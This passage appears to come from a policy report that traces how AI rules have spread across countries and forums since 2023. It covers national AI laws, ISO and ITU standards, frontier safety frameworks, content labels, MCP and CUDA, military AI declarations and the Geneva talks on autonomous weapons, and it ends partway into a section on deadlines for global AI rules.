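The dispute over the telecommunication regulations was still open when delegates arrived. RCC's *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations* (2026) lists the three options the expert group left them: suspend the discussion until a consensus emerges, reconvene the group, or call a new treaty conference. The EU opposed a new conference (Council of the European Union, *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026*, 2026). The Internet Society's *Background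 Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) warned that a new conference could revive the Dubai split. Two days before the opening, a group of African countries proposed changes to how the ITU reviews the regulations, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. China had submitted a proposal on governments' role in managing domain names in scripts such as Chinese and Arabic, but the public register doesn't show whether China wanted to expand that role (CircleID, *ITU Receives New IPv6 and Internet Governance Proposals Ahead of November Conference*).

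Nobody outside the delegations can yet check how these disputes ended. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that the ITU's closing announcement doesn't explain how they were resolved and that only authorised users can read the provisional texts. According to the announcement, 158 countries signed the conference's Final Acts, so there was no obvious repeat of Dubai. But the Internet Society had expected no changes to the ITU's founding treaties this year, so signing probably committed governments to much less than it did in 2012.

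Governments agreed that the ITU should do more work on AI, including standards for security and for connecting different systems, and should help developing countries build technical skills. The agreement extends a mandate from the 2022 conference and gives ITU members a place to propose voluntary AI standards.

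## Whose civilian AI rules and standards have spread so far

Since 2023, governments and companies have adopted enough AI rules and standards to test the four views with evidence from AI itself. Their reasons are harder to establish than what they adopted. For example, Kazakhstan, South Korea and Vietnam all brought general AI laws into force between January and March 2026. They may have copied another government's rules, or all three may have become concerned about AI at about the same time because of ChatGPT.

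### Telling diffusion from coincidence

In *Introduction*, which opens a journal symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) say that a policy diffuses when other countries' earlier choices systematically affect a government's own choice. They assume by default that each government decides independently, so a researcher who claims diffusion has to show that domestic conditions can't explain the pattern.

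They describe four ways for one country's policy to affect another's, and each should leave different evidence. In coercion, a powerful state changes the incentives of weaker ones, so a researcher should be able to name that state, show that it wanted the policy and find that the adopters depended on it. In competition, governments copy their economic rivals for fear of losing investment or exports. In learning, governments adopt a policy after it has succeeded elsewhere. In emulation, they copy a country they admire without much evidence that its policy works.

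Learning is a poor explanation for why countries copy the EU's high-risk rules, because nobody can have seen the rules succeed before they start in December 2027. Coercion doesn't fit well either, because the EU has not made market access or aid depend on having a similar AI law. That leaves emulation, or haste, where a ministry short of time uses the most complete text available. Competition may explain the weak parts of AI laws better than the strong parts, since a government that fears losing investment will hesitate to fine anyone before its neighbours do. But lobbying by local companies would have the same effect.

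Wording can also help show whether one government borrowed from another. Two governments might independently decide to treat medical AI more strictly than video games, but they are unlikely to choose the same unusual number or list of categories by chance.

### What twenty jurisdictions have written

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed recent comparison, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They chose places that regulate AI but have no frontier developer, including the EU, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, India and Britain. They searched each jurisdiction's official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites using the same list of terms. They kept 101 documents and sorted the provisions into four functions: assessing systemic risk, testing models, banning certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.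 They also recorded where a complete search found nothing, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

Sixteen of the twenty had provisions on at least three of the four functions, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. The gap was widest for testing, where 6 of 136 provisions were binding and 90 relied at least partly on organisations assessing themselves.

The study also found that many governments have taken up the EU AI Act's idea of high-risk systems, which depends on what people use the AI for. Schwab and colleagues found no government outside South Korea that had adopted the Act's separate category of general-purpose models by name. Seventeen jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or something close to it, but only the EU and South Korea also use a measurable trigger such as training compute. This fits the 2022 forecast by Siegmann and Anderljung,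 who were most confident about high-risk products.

The study has two weaknesses as a test of whose rules have spread. Schwab and colleagues based their categories partly on the AI Act, as they acknowledge, so the EU was likely to score well. They also contradict themselves on South Korea. Their summary says that only the EU requires model developers to test their models, but a later passage counts Article 30 of the Korean act as a second such requirement. Which passage is right depends on whether Article 30 counts as a requirement, since it asks companies to make an effort to get high-impact AI certified.

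### Five national laws

Vietnam and Kazakhstan were not in that sample. The table compares their laws with those of South Korea and Japan, and with Brazil's bill.

| Country and status | Risk classes | General-purpose models | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: in force since 22 January 2026 | "High-impact" AI in 11 areas | Extra duties above 10²⁶ calculations, if two other tests are met | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), mostly deferred for at least a year |
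| Japan: fully in force since September 2025 | None | Voluntary guidelines | None |
| Vietnam: in force since 1 March 2026 | High, medium and low | The law classifies systems, not models | Fines set by government decree |
| Kazakhstan: in force since January 2026 | High, medium and minimal, with a list of bans | No separate class | Small administrative fines |
| Brazil: Senate passed the bill in December 2024; not law by the end of July 2026 | Banned and high-risk uses | Duties on developers, with more for systemic risk | Up to 2% of Brazilian revenue, capped at 50 million reais per violation |

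South Korea's AI act borrows from both the EU and the United States. Its definition of an AI system resembles the EU's, and it also asks companies to assess effects on fundamental rights (Choi, *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*). But it has no list of banned practices like the EU's, and much of it is about promoting the industry. Its compute threshold is ten times the EU's and matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order and, later, California's SB 53. The rules tied to this threshold apply only to models that also use state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. When the rules took effect, the Korean government believed that no existing model in the world met all the criteria (Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first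 in world*).

South Korea did not adopt penalties on the EU's scale. Its largest fine is tens of thousands of times smaller than the one the EU could impose on a large AI company. The ministry is also holding off on investigations and fines during 2026, except in cases of serious harm. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

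Korean companies still don't know exactly what the law covers. Six months after it took effect, industry was asking for clearer criteria for high-impact AI (Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026)). In November a lawyer at a large Seoul firm complained that the law doesn't make clear who has which duties, or who is responsible when an AI agent causes an accident (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Ten days earlier, South Korea's national AI strategy committee had told ministries to clarify existing duties before adding new ones. Legislators had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months (김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

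Vietnam is the clearest case of copying. Rajah & Tann Asia thinks Vietnam took many of its law's concepts straight from the EU's AI Act (*New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*). Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law* calls the law a "clear manifestation of the Brussels effect". Vietnam had passed a looser framework in mid-2025 and drafted a replacement in less than three months, which would have been hard without a model to work from.

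Vietnam then dropped some of what it had borrowed from the EU. Digital Watch's *Vietnam unveils draft AI law inspired by EU model* describes a draft with four risk tiers, strict duties for powerful general-purpose models and fines based on revenue. The final law has three tiers and, according to Digital Watch's *Vietnam AI Law establishes comprehensive risk based governance framework*, emphasizes digital sovereignty and building national AI capacity more than the EU's law does. In July 2026 the government published a list of 46 high-risk systems (Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Identifies 46 High-Risk AI Systems Under New AI Law* (2026)). Vietnam will therefore have experience applying EU-style high-risk rules before the EU does.

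Kazakhstan's law also ranks systems by risk and, like the AI Act, bans practices such as social scoring and manipulating people without their knowledge. The country's president has warmly praised WAICO, so diplomatic support for China evidently doesn't stop a government from using European categories. The provisions on a national AI platform, which gives local developers data and computing power, draw less on the European model.

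Japan chose a law without risk classes or fines. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance, and companies have a duty to cooperate. This approach is closer to American practice than to European law, but it also reflects how Japan regulates other industries. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan has also spread a norm of its own through the G7's Hiroshima process, which it led in 2023. The process produced a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced systems, and sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in the study belong to its group of supporters.

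Of the five, Brazil's bill is the closest to the AI Act on general-purpose models and has the largest fines, but it is the only one that isn't law. Unlike the AI Act, it would give artists and publishers a right to be paid when companies train models on their work. Brazil already has binding AI rules for a few sectors, such as its courts and election campaigns.

CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found few imitators of the AI Act. It named Peru, which has two laws but little capacity to enforce them, and draft laws in Canada and Brazil. Canada's bill died in January 2025 when parliament was suspended. Vietnam and Kazakhstan have since acted, so that count now looks too low, but CEPA is right that other governments have been slow to copy the expensive parts. None of the five countries in the table adopted China's domestic requirements to file models and pass tests on training data and political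 content.

The AI Act has also partly influenced companies outside the EU. A Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies found that 47% of those citing the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). The foundation describes the effect as "not yet broad-based". Citing a law is also much easier than applying it to customers it doesn't protect. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies' privacy policies still used the language of the GDPR, but that only Mistral, a French company, referred explicitly to the AI Act.

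### Management and surveillance standards

ISO/IEC 42001 has spread across political borders more easily than any of these laws. SC 42, the committee that wrote it, has an American secretariat but held its first meeting in Beijing, in April 2018. Its first chair, Wael William Diab, then worked for Huawei, and Chinese experts have led the committee's working group on computational methods. In 2024 China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, GB/T 45081, so Chinese and American companies can now follow the same text.

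Private auditors, not ISO, issue the certificates, and national accreditation bodies check the auditors. Since July 2025, a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set out what auditors need to know about AI. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic were among the early certificate holders.

The standard spread easily partly because it has so few substantive requirements. Companies in Shanghai and San Francisco can pass the same audit with very different ideas about what their models should refuse to do. Europe's standards bodies decided that the standard didn't meet the AI Act's requirements for quality management and began writing a separate one, EN 18286. If they finish it, companies will follow a shared standard for managing AI in general and a European one for selling high-risk systems in Europe.

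China has been more ambitious at the ITU. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, had made every proposal for surveillance standards at the ITU in the previous three years, and that about half had been approved. The proposals covered facial recognition and city monitoring, and some specified what cameras should be able to do and how systems should store images. Developing countries often base policy on ITU standards because they lack the staff to write their own.

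This is good evidence that China can get texts approved when few others turn up, but weaker evidence that the texts changed what countries bought. Hikvision and Dahua were already the world's largest makers of surveillance cameras, and a city that bought their equipment would have got Chinese specifications with or without the ITU.

### Safety frameworks for frontier models

American labs were the first to publish safety frameworks, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 sixteen companies from several countries promised to publish their own. Four more companies joined later, but not all of them kept the promise. By late 2025 the evaluator METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Nine were American, and the other three were from Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

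None of the twelve was Chinese, although Zhipu had signed in Seoul. Chinese organisations developed their own parallel versions. In December 2024, seventeen companies signed safety commitments, including on testing and transparency, through a Chinese industry alliance. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a risk framework for frontier models, with thresholds for dangerous capabilities much like those in American frameworks. The idea evidently spread to China, but Chinese labs have been less willing to publish company plans that outsiders can hold them to.

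California, the EU, New York and Illinois have since given such frameworks legal force. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 threatened to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, the order led Colorado, Utah and Texas to narrow or roll back legislation, but not California, New York or Illinois, the three states with frontier laws. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House circulated a draft that would turn the three states' approach into federal law.

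The order of events here is fairly convincing evidence of diffusion. The labs wrote frameworks first, and legislators then required similar documents, often with the same vocabulary. This could even count as learning, because legislators could see that the labs had published their plans without commercial harm, though they couldn't yet tell whether the plans made anyone safer.

### Labels for AI-made content

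China, the EU and a mostly American group of companies all want people to be able to tell when AI made an image, video or recording, but they have chosen different methods. China moved first with a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, which took effect on 1 September 2025. It requires a label that people can see or hear. On an image, the label's text must be at least 5% of the length of the shorter side. The file's metadata must also identify the company that generated the content. Platforms must check for this hidden label and warn users when they find it. If it is missing but the content looks artificial, they must label the content as suspected AI.

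The industry specification, C2PA, comes from a coalition that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. A camera or AI program attaches a cryptographically signed record of how it made the file. If someone changes the file without updating the record, the signature no longer matches. But anyone can remove the record, and platforms often do so by accident when they compress an upload. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a labelled AI video to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told users that it wasn't real, in a description they had to click to see.

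The EU's law requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, but doesn't specify a format. People who publish deepfakes must also disclose them. These duties began in August 2026, but systems already on sale had until 2 December to start marking their output, so there is almost no evidence yet of how well companies comply. Drafts of the EU's labelling code asked for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, a requirement the C2PA standard could partly meet.

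The idea of labelling AI-generated content has spread quickly. South Korea and Vietnam require labels, and California set its disclosure law to start on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's duties. In October 2025, India proposed that labels cover at least a tenth of an image, a stricter size rule than China's, but it dropped that requirement from the final version in February 2026.

No metadata format has prevailed, and perhaps none needs to. TikTok, founded by a Chinese company, joined C2PA in 2024, while its sister app in China follows GB 45438. One file can easily carry both kinds of metadata, much as an iPhone could support both WAPI and ordinary Wi-Fi. Which format prevails will matter more if a government requires platforms to reject content without its preferred label.

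### Protocols and chip software

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect models with outside tools. A company that runs a database, for example, can set up an MCP server, which sends the AI application a list of the functions it offers. The model picks a function, the application sends the request, and the server returns the result. Before MCP, developers often had to write a separate connection for each pair of application and tool. With 10 applications and 100 tools, that could mean writing 1,000 connections, instead of adding MCP support once to each of the 110 applications and tools.

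OpenAI and Google adopted MCP in the spring of 2025, and so did Alibaba and Tencent on their cloud platforms. By December 2025, MCP had more than 10,000 public servers, and Anthropic had given it to a foundation that OpenAI co-founded under the Linux Foundation. The donation probably helped MCP spread, because rivals no longer had to worry that Anthropic would change it to suit itself.

Chinese developers have proposed alternatives, such as the Agent Network Protocol, which aims to let agents find and identify one another across the internet. The ITU's members have now given it a mandate to work on connecting AI systems. None of these efforts has nearly as many users as MCP, but they could still succeed in areas that MCP handles less well, particularly proving an agent's identity. MCP's success gives the United States little control, since a Chinese agent can use the protocol to do things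 that American law would forbid.

Chip software is harder to switch. Programmers write code for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007 and which now has nearly two decades of libraries and training behind it. In August 2025 Huawei said it would make its equivalent, CANN, open source, hoping that outside developers would improve it. Nvidia's licence terms restrict translating the output of its tools to run on rival chips. This fits Katz and Shapiro's prediction that the company with fewer users will be more open.

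DeepSeek's experience suggests CUDA's advantage is real, though shrinking. According to the *Financial Times* in August 2025, Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but repeated problems forced it back to Nvidia's for training. It kept Huawei's for the easier task of running the finished model. In January 2026 Zhipu released an image model trained entirely on Huawei hardware. South Korea wants to depend on neither company. Its new AI task forces are supposed to test at least ten combinations of Korean models and Korean chips (김).

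### Chinese models on American chips

Chinese companies have done best with open-weight models. A study by researchers at MIT, Hugging Face and elsewhere found that Chinese models accounted for about 17% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, the share of weekly use going to Chinese open-weight models rose from about 1% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

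Large companies were much more cautious. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that open-weight models handled 11% of enterprise use and Chinese ones only 1%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic. Its survey covered American companies, so the worldwide share was probably higher. Downloads exaggerate use, since one developer can download a model many times and never build anything with it. All these figures are about a year old, and the Chinese models have improved a lot since.

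Some people expect Chinese standards to spread with Chinese AI models. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) argues that engineers in countries that adopt the models improve Chinese technology for free when they build tools around it, which is plausible. It also argues that these countries tie themselves to architecture and hardware requirements that China dictates. That doesn't fit current practice, because people outside China mostly run the models on Nvidia chips. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, nearly all the memory of eight Nvidia B200 chips. A ministry that wants to run Kimi K3 itself therefore needs expensive hardware, and for now the US Commerce Department has more control over access to that hardware than Beijing does.

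A country can build on a foreign AI model without adopting much of the law of the country that produced it. In late 2025 AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, built a version of its model for South-East Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen, after using American and other foundations for earlier versions. Singapore continued to regulate AI mainly through its own voluntary framework and testing toolkit.

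Hosted models bring more of their home country's rules than downloadable ones do, because the supplier keeps control. Foreign customers learned this in June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic take two models offline. Executives later told *Politico* that the order had unnerved them and could undercut the American export programme, to which 78 companies had applied, according to Zweifel-Keegan. A foreign government that wants to avoid losing access in this way has a reason to prefer downloadable weights, whoever made them.

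Training programmes might spread AI rules more effectively than AI models do. *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (Mbachu, 2026) describes young people in Burkina Faso learning about AI on an American-sponsored course, and Indonesian and Laotian trainees in eastern China learning industrial automation along with the Chinese perspective on AI. Some of them may later write their countries' AI rules, but it is too early to tell whether the courses will influence what they write.

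### A tally of the cases

A case supports one of the four views only if the rules spread through the mechanism that view describes. The national laws therefore only partly support the view that the largest regulated market sets the rules. Vietnam used European categories, but not because the EU offered it anything or because companies that already followed the AI Act had lobbied for them. Safety frameworks support two views, because the technology leader's companies invented them and regulators made them binding.

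| Case | What has spread | View it supports |
|---|---|---|
| National AI laws | The EU's risk classes, with weaker penalties | Largest regulated market, in part |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | One management standard in China and the West | No single power |
| Facial recognition standards at the ITU | Approved Chinese texts; unclear effect on buyers | Infrastructure and support of most states, weakly |
| Frontier safety frameworks | An American company practice, now law in some places | Technology leader, then largest regulated market |
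| Content labels | The duty to label, without a common format | No single power |
| Model Context Protocol | An American protocol that Chinese companies also use | Technology leader, for a de facto standard only |
| CUDA | American chip software, with a Chinese rival growing at home | Technology leader, for a de facto standard only |
| Open-weight models | Chinese models, mostly without Chinese rules | None clearly |

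## Whether US-led norms on military AI have spread

Military AI is a more direct test of whether the technology leader sets the rules, because the US government wrote its own text and asked other governments to endorse it. Safety frameworks for frontier models, by contrast, began with American companies. The American lead is harder to measure in military AI, since Ukraine and Russia have much more recent experience of fighting with drones. But when the United States published its text in 2023, it had the best models and the largest defence budget.

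### The Political Declaration

American officials launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at a conference in The Hague in February 2023. Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's senior arms control official, invited all states to join in implementing the norms, according to IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*. The United States revised the text after consulting other governments and reissued it that November with ten measures.

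Governments that endorse the declaration accept that military AI must comply with international law and operate within "a responsible human chain of command and control". Most of the measures concern good management. Under the declaration, senior officials should oversee the uses with the gravest consequences, lawyers should review new systems, and engineers should test each system for a clearly defined use. Operators need training in a system's limits, and commanders should be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

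The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't ban any weapon. It also defines AI very broadly, as the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* shows, so it covers a program that schedules truck repairs as well as one that selects targets. The United States gave up little by adopting it, because the Pentagon had issued its own ethical principles for AI in 2020.

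By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the declaration, according to *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* (Vergun), a Pentagon news report. A year later, the State Department's list had 58. The South China Morning Post reported that the endorsers include Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Libya and the Dominican Republic also endorsed it. China, Russia, India and Brazil did not.

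The endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), published that month by the Washington think tank CNAS, called the declaration a "blueprint for a growing consensus". There has been little public sign of the groups' work since President Trump took office in January 2025, though his administration doesn't appear to have withdrawn from the declaration.

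### Three summits on military AI

The Hague conference was the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands organised with South Korea. Each summit has produced a voluntary text separate from the American one.

| Text | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
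| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 | No | No |

The first two totals come from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. China backed the Call to Action in 2023, although a Reuters report in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, suggests that China backed neither of the earlier texts.

In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration on the day. The total had reached 45 by July, according to the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spanish Foreign Ministry, 2026). The text has 20 principles, on subjects such as human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, risk assessment and testing. Countries were to share information about how they oversee military AI only where this was "consistent with national security", so the principles would not have forced any country to reveal much.

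Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, among the closest US allies, signed even though the United States did not. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had all endorsed the Political Declaration, are not on Spain's list of signatories. They may have been following the United States or may not have wanted to accept new limits on their weapons while Russia was fighting a war nearby. RSIS doubts there will be a fourth summit.

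### Human control over nuclear weapons

The first version of the Political Declaration also included a provision that states should keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. The United States dropped this from the November 2023 version, but a year later it got a similar commitment from China, which had not endorsed either version.

President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China's account of the meeting was similar. They did not sign a treaty or arrange any inspections. They also didn't define human control, so the term could cover an officer who has two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation.

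Neither government has publicly gone back on the Lima statement. The month after it was issued, Congress passed a defence law that made it policy to keep humans involved in nuclear decisions. The agreement on military decisions that Bessent reported after the Shenzhen meeting sounds broader than the Lima statement but is vaguer.

In December 2025 the United States voted against a UN General Assembly resolution demanding human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Russia, Britain and France also voted against it. But Britain and France had joined the United States in 2022 in promising to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, so a vote against the resolution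 doesn't necessarily mean opposition to the norm. The resolution covered the whole system of warning, communication and command, while Biden and Xi spoke only about the decision to use the weapons.

The Lima norm has probably lasted because it is easy to keep. Whatever the other side does, no president wants a computer to start a nuclear war without human approval, so neither side gains much by cheating. Autonomous weapons are much closer to the prisoner's dilemma, because a drone that picks its own targets keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link.

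### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which already restricts landmines, blinding lasers and some other weapons. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In October 2023 UN Secretary-General Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, called on governments to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and "conclude such negotiations by 2026", according to NE Herald's *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*. By March 2026 the chair of the Geneva talks was saying that governments would realistically miss the deadline, ThePrint reported.

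Most governments have supported action on lethal autonomous weapons for years. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that the committee voted 164 to 5 for the draft in 2023, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted for it, Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained. The full Assembly passed another resolution in 2024 by 166 to 3, with only Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed (United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*).

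In December 2025 the United States voted against the resolution for the first time, but it passed by 164 to 6, with China abstaining again. Burundi and Israel were the only other new opponents compared with the year before. In October 2026 the number in favour was 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The American reversal therefore reduced support for the resolution very little, although the text was easy to support because it mostly encouraged governments to keep talking.

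In September 2026 the experts in Geneva agreed on a text that defines autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards treaty talks. The CCW's review conference in November had to decide whether to start those talks. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding agreement or were open to one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures (Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026)).

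*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the account is detailed and the outcome matches other reports. On Friday the draft provided for negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then gave up the word "protocol", and by about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft no longer specified whether the result would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the draft by 3:30 a.m.

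The UN arms conference gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by consensus. Governments will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen as falling short (Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). Governments have missed the 2026 target by at least two years.

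The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, and it has avoided a treaty for now because of the consensus rule, not because of its lead in AI. Russia, which is well behind in AI, had the same veto and used it more aggressively. The veto could block new rules, but it did not persuade other governments to adopt the voluntary norms that Washington says it prefers.

Since 2018, China's diplomats have said they would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But their definition covers only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, and few armed forces would want such a weapon.

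### How many adopters, and which ones

Political scientists have a rough threshold for when a norm is likely to spread widely. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, describes a norm's "life cycle" in three stages. In the first, committed people and governments try to persuade others to adopt the norm. If enough do, it reaches a tipping point and the second stage begins, a cascade in which governments join partly because others have and they want to look respectable. In the third, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

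Finnemore and Sikkink found that norms seldom tip before about a third of all states have adopted them. The Political Declaration's 58 endorsers are just short of that:

58 ÷ 193 = 30%

The declaration had 58 endorsers, seven short of the 65 needed to reach a third of the UN's 193 members. The A Coruña text has 45 endorsers, or 23% of the membership.

These percentages are only a rough guide. The threshold comes from a handful of cases, such as votes for women and the ban on landmines, and reaching that minimum does not guarantee that a norm will spread. Endorsing a voluntary text also requires less than the changes in law that Finnemore and Sikkink had in mind. The UN resolution on autonomous weapons had the support of 164 states, or 85%, but there was no sign of a cascade among the countries that build the weapons.

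Finnemore and Sikkink argue that some states matter more than others, and they call a state critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without it. About 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. Finnemore and Sikkink think it helped that Britain and France, which made landmines, backed the ban that year. A promise from a country that had never made or used them would have changed very little.

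The Political Declaration has 58 endorsers, which is less than a third of UN member states. Seven more endorsements from small states with no military AI would take it past a third without affecting how anyone fights. If only China and Russia joined, it would still be below a third, but it would have the support of the three largest nuclear powers, which it has never come close to having. The endorsers in 2023 were mostly American allies and partners, which suggests that existing alliances did more to spread the norm than the quality of American technology did.

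A norm can take hold without every critical state. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, which Canada and other supporters negotiated outside the CCW after talks there produced a weak result. Løvold thinks supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons should now look for another forum too. But a norm can lose critical states even after it has passed its tipping point. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack.

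### Slow spread or a change of policy

One explanation for the Political Declaration's record is that voluntary norms spread slowly. The declaration had 47 endorsers by November 2023 but gained only 11 more in the following year, before Trump returned to office. The United States had probably signed up the most willing governments first, and the rest were harder to persuade. China had also declined to join while Biden was still promoting the declaration.

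Other voluntary texts about war have spread at very different speeds. The Montreux Document on private military companies started with 17 states in 2008 and took more than a decade to reach the high fifties. The Safe Schools Declaration, which promises to protect schools and universities in wartime, started with 37 states in 2015 and had more than 100 within five years, without the United States. By comparison, 58 endorsers in 21 months is not slow for the US-led declaration on military AI. Norway and a few other governments kept recruiting for Safe Schools throughout, which shows that a voluntary norm can grow well past a third of the world's states if its sponsors keep working on it, although protecting schools is a more popular cause than testing targeting software.

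The other explanation is that the United States, the declaration's sponsor, changed its mind. The best evidence is its vote against a separate UN resolution on military AI, which passed 167 to 5 in December 2025. The United States joined Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in opposing it, even though the resolution's main practical effect was to arrange informal talks in Geneva. Two months later, Washington did not endorse the A Coruña text, although it had endorsed both earlier ones. This record puts it in a weak position to ask other governments to sign its own declaration.

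This probably explains why the Political Declaration stalled, because the United States recruited the endorsers and organised their meetings. It explains less of the drop at A Coruña, where the text wasn't American and many governments signed without the United States. The UN votes suggest that other countries don't automatically follow when the United States changes its position.

A dated list of endorsements since January 2025 would help to separate the two explanations. At the earlier pace of 11 a year, the declaration would have reached 65 states around July 2025. Endorsements that continued more slowly would suggest ordinary slow spread. A halt within weeks of the change of government in Washington would suggest that the declaration stalled because of its sponsor, especially if cables or interviews showed that American diplomats had stopped asking states to endorse it.

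Researchers could also ask governments why they endorsed the Seoul text but not the A Coruña one. If they mention Russia, the security explanation is stronger than either of the other two. If they mention pressure from Washington, or uncertainty about what it wanted, the sponsor matters more.

The practices of the endorsers' armed forces would be stronger evidence than signatures that the norm has spread. If Japan or the Netherlands has introduced the declaration's legal reviews and tests since 2025, the norm is spreading without American support, and counts of endorsers won't show it. If a later American president promotes the declaration again, a quick rise in endorsements would suggest that the loss of American support had been holding it back.

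## Whether global AI rules need a near-term deadline

People have set several deadlines for AI rules, including a 2026 target for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Most of the other deadlines come with a warning that rules will be much harder to agree on later. If the warnings are wrong, governments would often do better to wait, because they would know more when they wrote the rules.

### The deadlines and their results

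More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025, with the support of over 50 organisations. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. The campaign's examples include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without permission. The signatories asked for limits that outsiders could verify and that governments would enforce on every developer of advanced AI.

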